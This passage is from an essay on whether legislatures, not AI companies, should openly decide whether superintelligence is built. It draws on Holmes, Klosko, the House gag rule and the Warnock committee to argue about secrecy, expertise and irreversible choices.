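A government might also keep a question off the agenda to protect secrets. In the Second World War, most members of Congress voted money for the atomic bomb without knowing what it was for, and a public debate would have alerted Germany. A debate about superintelligence could reveal how far a country's laboratories have got, or how it would catch a rival cheating on a treaty. But AI companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, so a legislature could debate in public whether it approves of that aim and hear the sensitive details behind closed doors.

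The argument from expertise is that most people don't know enough to decide. Battiston and colleagues found some support for this. When they asked how language models such as ChatGPT work, only 24 per cent of the control group chose the correct answer, prediction, from three options, compared with the roughly 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Few voters or legislators can judge whether a laboratory will be able to control a superintelligence, so they need advice from people who understand the technology.

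Experts disagree about the danger, however, and many of the best informed work for the companies. Knowing the odds also isn't enough to decide how much risk a cure for cancer is worth. A legislature can take advice without giving up the decision, as Parliament did when it enacted the Warnock committee's recommended limit. It can also delegate decisions openly, as Congress did with approving new medicines. In both cases legislators chose how far to rely on experts and could later change the law.

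### A silence that nobody voted for

No legislature voted to leave the question of building superintelligence to companies. This weakens any defence based on Holmes, because Klosko explains that Holmes was interested in how democratic majorities prevent themselves from taking certain actions, and a restraint that no majority chose is hard to defend as self-restraint. In a review that shares the title of Holmes's book *Passions and Constraint*, St. John objects that Holmes refused to admit any necessary tension between majority rule and limits on the majority. If there is a tension even when a majority limits itself, it must be greater when nobody consulted the majority.

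An open vote also has practical advantages. Because the House voted on its gag rule, northern voters could find out which members had supported it. The 1836 version lapsed at the end of the session, so members had to vote again to keep it, and in 1844 its opponents had a specific rule to repeal. People who want a legislature to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence have no such rule to repeal. But an open vote can still silence people unfairly, as it did in 1837 when the House voted that slaves had no right to petition it.

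The House could rescind its rule after eight years, though the people who had spent those years in slavery could not get them back. If a company built a superintelligence that nobody could control, no later legislature could undo it. Thomas Jefferson thought that laws should expire with each generation, so that the dead would not bind the living. James Madison replied, as Klosko recounts, that this would be unworkable in practice, and Holmes sides with Madison because people need to be able to rely on the future. That is a good answer for constitutions, which later majorities can amend, but not for a decision that later generations can't reverse.

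Waiting can do irreversible harm too. Patients may die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured, and an authoritarian state that built one first might keep its power permanently. But a country that waits can still decide to build later, provided nobody else has built one in the meantime. Because either choice could have irreversible results, legislatures have a strong reason to settle the question openly while they still can, whichever answer they prefer.
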